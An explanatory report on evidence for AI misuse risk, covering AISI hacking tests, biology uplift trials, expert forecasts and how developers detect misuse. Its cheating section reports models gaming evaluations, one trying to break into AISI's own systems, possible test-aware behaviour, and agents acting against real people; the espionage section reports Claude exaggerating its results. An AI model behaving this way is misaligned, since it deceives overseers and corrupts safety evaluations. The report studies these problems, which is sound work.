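Tests of this kind can more easily show that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that fails questions every weapon-maker would need answered probably can't help much, but one that answers them all may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers therefore also run trials with human participants. Once models began to pass the written tests, the companies could either treat the models as dangerous or sell them without safeguards while waiting for better evidence.

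Anthropic chose the first option, which caused little disruption. The classifiers blocked a narrow range of subjects, ordinary customers kept the model, and Anthropic now exempts trusted users who need answers on blocked topics. In the false-alarm example, banning a flagged model made sense only if a dangerous model would do more than about twice the harm of a mistaken ban. A mistaken filter does far less harm than a mistaken ban, so a company can justify a filter on much weaker evidence. Anthropic has kept the protections, and its 2026 policy commits it to keeping them at least as strong.

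In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking. It announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it that day with stronger protections. The early warning was correct, but it gave outsiders only a few weeks' notice, less than the 12 weeks defenders needed in the lead-time example.

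### AISI's hacking tests

Many of AISI's hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty. A person with a technical background but little security experience can typically solve the easiest, while the hardest require ten or more years of security experience.

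AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Even the first digit of such a score is unreliable. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today. This score for Mythos Preview differs more from its earlier score than from GPT-5.5's, so the evidence does not support ranking the two models. There is much stronger evidence that both could do most of the expert tasks.

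A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that contain a chain of weaknesses. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

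Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. That failure is hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't properly measure what it could do with the industrial part.

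AISI received a later version of the same model within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, luck alone would give the later version of Mythos Preview a lead this large on the first range nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good at it. The result on the second range is better evidence of real improvement, because no model had finished that range before. Either way, a government that tests each model only once, shortly before release, can miss a later change released under the same product name.

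A 30% success rate, though poor for most software, can be enough for an attacker who can try again, because they need to succeed only once. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83%. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as on AISI's ranges. On a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the attack.

### How fast the ability is growing

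To measure progress over time, AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would take, not the time the model takes. The method has four steps:

1. AISI assigns each capture-the-flag task an expert completion time. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
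2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. AISI fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.
4. It plots the horizons of the best models against time and fits an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

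In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its blog had listed no newer estimate as of late November 2026.

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*, which is 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. If a security team wrote a 12-month plan in November 2025 using the slower estimate, but horizons grew at the faster rate, models would reach the ability the team expected at the end of the plan after seven months.

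Alert thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a company considers the ability to complete 8-hour tasks critical and checks its models every six months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, an alert at 4.8 hours is just low enough. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model slightly below that alert could pass 11 hours before the next check, so the company would need to set the alert at 3.3 hours. To allow for this, Google says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

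The estimate is fairly robust to small changes in the data. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on a different set of software engineering tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. But AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and its estimate nearly halved in three months. An organization that reviews its defences once a year would do better to review them after events such as a new model finishing a range than to rely on an assumed growth rate.

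### What the scores leave out

The known weaknesses of these tests push in both directions, so officials cannot correct a score by simply marking it up or down.

AISI's test networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders, no software to stop them and no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI had put a path in each network for the model to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

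*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, describes more realistic tests, done with OpenAI on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that took control of the server process. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

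Irregular had also sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved more of the "hard" ones (39%) than the "medium" ones (30%), which suggests that people's predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any challenge in the top difficulty category. Both succeeded at about half of the separate tasks that tested evading detection, with Astra doing barely better.

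Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI rated the model Critical, a level defined by attacks on "hardened" targets. Both can be right, because most systems fall somewhere between undefended and fully hardened. But a threshold that depends on the word "hardened" gives the company considerable freedom to decide when a model has crossed it.

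Small token budgets lower scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Because longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed limit first cuts off the longest ones, which are the tasks that would reveal a new ability.

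The token budget also affects the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the growth curve was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months. AISI kept the low limit in its main series because it makes old and new models comparable, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The low limit is sensible for tracking progress, but it is a poor choice for estimating what an attacker could do today.

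Attackers could easily afford the larger budget. UK AISI calculated that a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost $1.19 at list prices. More computing can also make up for a weaker model. The security firm XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good as using Mythos Preview, and cheaper, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government that restricts only the best model may therefore gain less time than the gap in scores suggests.

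Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. Hacking scores are therefore more likely than medical scores to understate what a user could achieve with more tokens.

The best models have also reached the top of the scale. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, the longest takes 12 hours, and few human timings support these figures. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. This shows that its horizon is long, but a model twice as good would get the same score. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task, so it depends on extending the fitted curve. A test at its ceiling cannot register the next jump in ability, so it is most likely to fail when a warning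 matters most.

Models can raise their scores by cheating. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in the hacking tests sometimes tried it, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing system itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records of test runs by hand before publishing, and believe that no successful cheat has affected their published results. This review takes time, which could delay an urgent warning.

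Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which would make their scores a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is more realistic tests, and UK AISI is building ranges with active defences. But the more a test resembles a real attack, the more damage a mistake in setting it up can do. While comparing a new range with an old one in 122 runs of seven models, UK AISI found that some AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened security around its tests.

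### How far behind are open-weight models?

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models. These evaluations help to estimate lead time, the period between a warning prompted by a closed model and when an open-weight model matches it.

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed American models on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. Later that year it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking outperformed earlier open-weight models but was still worse at hacking than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both older models. By mid-2026 the gap had narrowed, although its size depends on what is measured.

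| Model | Tester and measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, all abilities | Leading US models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all abilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
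| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The 8-month figure for DeepSeek V4's lag behind the US frontier comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model was 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, so quoting only the 8-month figure in a discussion of hacking would overstate the time available.

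CAISI combines different tests using a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI then looks for the American model with the nearest score and compares dates.

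Independent testing also corrects developers' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that CAISI had written. Answers to public tests can end up in a model's training data, and keeping a test private avoids that. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, so without outside testers, defenders would have had no measurement of the model's hacking ability.

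UK AISI puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, and describes it as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders need 12 weeks, as in the lead-time example, and hear about an ability on the day the closed model comes out, a four-month lag (about 17 weeks) leaves them 5 weeks to spare and a seven-month lag leaves them 18. If the developer waits eight weeks to tell them, they will be 3 weeks late with a four-month lag.

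These lags show how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed models released by February 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The July test of Kimi K3 was an early sign of how soon open-weight models might match that jump. NIST reported that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of 10 attempts. Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights on 27 July, 16 weeks after Anthropic announced the first model to finish that range.

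But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 and finished the range in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10. An open-weight model had matched April's achievement once, within four months, but could not yet repeat it reliably. Defenders should therefore plan for an earlier date, when a persistent attacker might succeed by luck with a downloaded model, and a later one, when almost anyone could expect to succeed with one.

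## What biology trials and expert forecasts show

Testers can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. Because making a biological weapon would be dangerous and illegal, they instead test parts of that work, or harmless versions of it, and estimate what the results imply about the whole.

### Why biology is harder to warn of

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts can compare a model's hacking ability with methods intruders already use. Because biological attacks are rare, analysts have few cases for comparison, and Hersman expects a period in which "anxieties run high and shared context is low".

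A good written answer is also a poor predictor of success in a laboratory. Much of a biologist's skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot trial with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

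Experts disagree about how high this barrier is. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 that compared people using a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, with people using only the internet. The LLM group did no better, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many believe. The tasks were fairly basic, though, and a model can't help much when people succeed without it.

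Any result also depends on which attack the testers considered. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies focus too much on a lone person making a pandemic virus. Chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps, so a reassuring result about viruses does not apply to them. A trial of amateurs also does not measure the risk from a state weapons programme.

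### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same tasks. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use a model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. The graders should not know which volunteers had access to the model.

Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The ratio of the success rates is 2, but luck could account for some of the difference. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of trials. In this example, the interval runs from 0.99 to 4.05. Because it includes 1, meaning no effect, statisticians would call the doubling "not statistically significant". But it also includes 4, a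 fourfold increase, so the trial has not shown that the model is harmless.

The upper end of a trial's uncertainty interval matters most for early warning because it shows how large the effect could plausibly be. Small trials produce wide intervals, so they can seldom rule out a serious effect.

### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial meant as a "tripwire", a test whose result would signal a need for caution and further testing. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All participants could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks covering stages of an attack from idea to execution, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

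On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' gain may have been larger because they used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

The trial had about 25 people in each of its four subgroups, so it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also warned against relying on statistical significance alone, since nobody had established how large an effect would be dangerous. It tried using a score of 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The trial could not really serve as a tripwire until OpenAI decided which result would trigger which response.

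The same year, RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study in which teams played attackers and planned a biological attack with or without a model. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. But the teams used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together. An attacker with a jailbreak might have got more help from the same models.

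### The planning trial behind the May 2025 decision

Anthropic ran a similar trial before it released Claude Opus 4, using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, people with only the internet averaged 25% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

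Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 times or more, or a gain of 0.8 in the raw score, would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

This caution was statistically sound. The system card reports each average with an uncertainty of plus or minus 13 percentage points. The plausible range for the uplift extends past 2.8 whether that figure is a standard deviation or a 95% margin of error.

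No result could have reached the upper limit, which marked danger, by either measure. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of 4 times and a gain of 0.75. The trial could therefore clear the model or leave doubt, but it could not show that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic therefore needed other evidence, which was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

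Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic.

### The laboratory trial

The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

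Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them equipment and materials but no instructions. The main measure, which they chose before the trial began, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end of that interval, about 17% of novices would succeed with a model. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

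The trial was inconclusive mainly because the tasks were hard. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the lower success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

The results for separate tasks suggest that the models helped a little. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In keeping human cells alive, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

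Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they chose in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair reading for the AI models and users in the trial.

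A determined attacker would probably get more help from AI than the trial's participants did, so the result is not a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and no participant could study outside the sessions. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, and carry the work from one stage to the next, which the trial did not require.

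### Why models can beat specialists and still help novices little

Models had already overtaken specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the non-profit SecureBio, covers problems in laboratory work. Test-takers score on a question only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. By April 2025, the leading model had outperformed 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities.

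The UK AI Security Institute got similar results with its own private questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with relevant doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology, and the best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%.

Novices can use some of this knowledge, at least on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the study had only 57 participants. Ten answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and the other 47 typically did one long computing task each.

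The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, which weakens the comparison. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that the novices failed to elicit the models' best answers or overruled correct ones.

AISI found that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group had, which is 2.7 times the share.

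These results are compatible with Active Site's because the trials measured different things. An expert who writes a test question supplies the technical terms and relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In Active Site's trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes.

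Testing only novices could miss the first people a model makes dangerous, because trained biologists are better able than novices to ask the right questions and reject bad answers. In 2026 Anthropic reported a planning trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with models and 0.37 without them, although none of the plans was fully workable.

AISI has been more definite than Active Site about laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI concluded that novices with access to a model can complete difficult tasks in a wet lab (one where people handle cells and chemicals). That does not by itself establish uplift, since a few of Active Site's novices succeeded without a model. To establish it, AISI would need to publish the success rates of novices with and without a model.

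### Why a null result goes out of date

A finding of no significant effect applies only to the models tested. RAND's study found no significant difference with models from 2023, while Anthropic's trial, which had a similar design, found a large one with a model from 2025. In Anthropic's results, uplift rose from 1.53 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to 2.53 times with Opus 4 three months later. That increase is too large to ignore, though some of it may be due to chance because the groups were so small.

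Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Active Site published the results of its trial about 34 weeks after the first session. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, so participants could use it only for the last two weeks. CAISI has estimated that open-weight models are 6 to 8 months behind leading American models across all abilities. If the lag in biology is similar, then by the time a trial's results appear, anyone could download a model as capable as those used in it.

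### What experts forecast

Forecasts can cover questions that trials cannot test, such as whether anyone will attempt an attack. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

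The median expert put it at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. But only months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched a top team.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's later survey of another 77 people. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had by then reached the milestone that was supposed to multiply the risk by five. The earlier forecast therefore doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people, but the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made its estimate higher. People may be bad at predicting how much a future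 event would change their minds.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the results of Active Site's trial before seeing them. They expected 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters said 16%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

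Forecasters underestimated models on written tests and overestimated them in the laboratory, so no single correction would fix both errors.

Evidence from outside biology mostly confirms that forecasters underestimate how well AI models will do on tests. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but in August 2025 he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

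Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which found the median prediction for the end of 2025 about right on several tests, including FrontierMath. The clear exception was Cybench, a hacking test, on which forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%.

Todd's examples mostly concern test scores, and none involve biology. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Governments should therefore expect models to pass biology tests earlier than experts predict, but should not assume that laboratory ability will follow on the same schedule.

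### What would justify a restriction

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deciding whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how a model would lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. A government that wants to restrict a model also needs evidence that doing so would reduce the danger. Withdrawing a model achieves little if attackers have already downloaded another that gives them the same help.

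Trials could measure this by giving the comparison group the best model already available to everyone. Anthropic instead compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2023. That comparison shows how much danger AI has added in total, but it overstates how much withdrawing one model would reduce it.

A high score on specialist questions justifies examining a model more closely. It also justifies narrow filters like those Anthropic adopted in 2025, because they are cheap. It cannot justify withdrawing the model, because vaccine researchers need many of the same answers. To justify measures stronger than filters, testers would have to show that people can use the answers and that the questions cover the steps at which real attempts at misuse fail.

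A planning trial would be stronger evidence if the whole confidence interval lay above a limit set in advance and specialists judged the plans workable. The Opus 4 trial met neither condition, so its results are a much better reason for using filters than they would have been for withholding the model.

The most persuasive evidence would be a large increase in the number of people who complete a whole sequence of laboratory work. If success rose from 5% to 25%, a new trial of Active Site's size would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the change. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in Active Site's trial. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would therefore give good warning of large jumps, but it could miss a gradual rise.

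A clear fivefold increase would be strong grounds for limiting biological help to vetted users and delaying the release of open weights. It would not mean a fivefold increase in outbreaks, because an attacker also needs intent, materials and a way to avoid being caught. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought such a result would roughly double the risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Forecasts are more useful for deciding what to prepare for. If AI raised the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, that would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, enough to justify substantial spending on defences. But a forecast about AI in general doesn't show which model to restrict, and because the two panels' estimates conflict, they are a weak basis for an emergency order.

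Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a package of protections. The package included safeguards against jailbreaks, a ban on open weights for frontier models, and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts judged the package as a whole, so their estimate does not show how much the ban on open weights would contribute. DNA screening is the easiest of these measures to justify, because it also works against attackers who use no AI and does not take models away from biologists.

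## What companies see when AI is in use

A company has to examine the requests its customers send to learn what people do with its model. This evidence usually comes later than a test score, because it doesn't exist until someone has tried to misuse the model. But it can show who the attackers are, what they want and how far they get.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers that score conversations for signs of harm. One flagged request is seldom strong evidence of harm, because defenders and attackers ask for similar help. The company looks for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses or near-identical prompts. Analysts then read the flagged material, work out what the people behind the linked accounts are doing, and close those accounts. They may also warn victims, other companies and the police, and they use what they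 learn to improve the classifiers.

Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Such leads are valuable because criminals rarely use only one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some use different AI models at different stages. Each developer then has records of only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

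Attackers also hide behind legitimate customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A thief can use the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with the owners' own. To catch this, a company has to notice a change in the customer's behaviour, which is hard if it keeps no record of earlier behaviour.

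### What keeping the records adds

Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it stopped offering this for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 the company has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

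The rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. A classifier that checks each request alone would record these as hundreds of unrelated refusals, but comparing stored requests can show that they come from one persistent attacker.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. That is barely long enough to cover some of the campaigns Anthropic found. The hacktivist's campaign lasted a month, and another group used one stolen key for about three weeks. If the police report a slow campaign two months after it began, the early requests will probably be gone unless they looked suspicious at the time.

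By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Many customers still objected, and in June Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see privileged or confidential material, and a reviewer at an AI company may not qualify.

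On 1 September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic was changing its data retention policy for businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that, under the new policy, a business can keep the records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of hacking, biological misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

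This should work well against stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It is weaker when the culprit is an employee and the firm would rather keep the matter quiet. If Anthropic's analysts no longer read the flagged requests, they will find it harder to connect an attack on one customer with an attack on another. The change also opened a temporary gap, because Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the new system was ready.

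### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of misuse came to light before any of these rules. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. It closed the group's accounts and told victims and authorities while it investigated, then published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) summarises the main claims: the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, the model did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

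Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, so the attackers had to check them. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

The 80–90% figure describes how much of the labour the model did. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps. One decision by an experienced spy can matter more than a thousand automated scans, so the model may have supplied much less of the skill than of the labour.

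Outsiders could not check the figure, because only Anthropic had the records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an intruder. Without them, other organisations could not test Anthropic's account or search their own networks for the same group. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because it made the model look capable and the company look vigilant.

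These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentage and to treat the attribution to China as one company's judgement, but weaker reasons to doubt that a model can run most of an intrusion. Eight months later, a victim's own logs recorded an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups it describes.

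### New abilities or faster crimes?

A month before Anthropic published the espionage case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described criminals adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI found no sign that its models gave them new offensive abilities. Much of what companies reported in 2026 still fits that description.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation from OpenAI's October 2026 report. The operation set up a fake research centre to spread propaganda in Latin America, a kind of front organisation that governments used long before chatbots existed. Its operators used ChatGPT to help run the campaign, but much of the centre's published work came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

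Anthropic's cases show a much larger change in speed. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used AI agents to collect login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another break-in, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. If the agents work as intended, such groups can now recover from detection with very little of the time and money it used to take.

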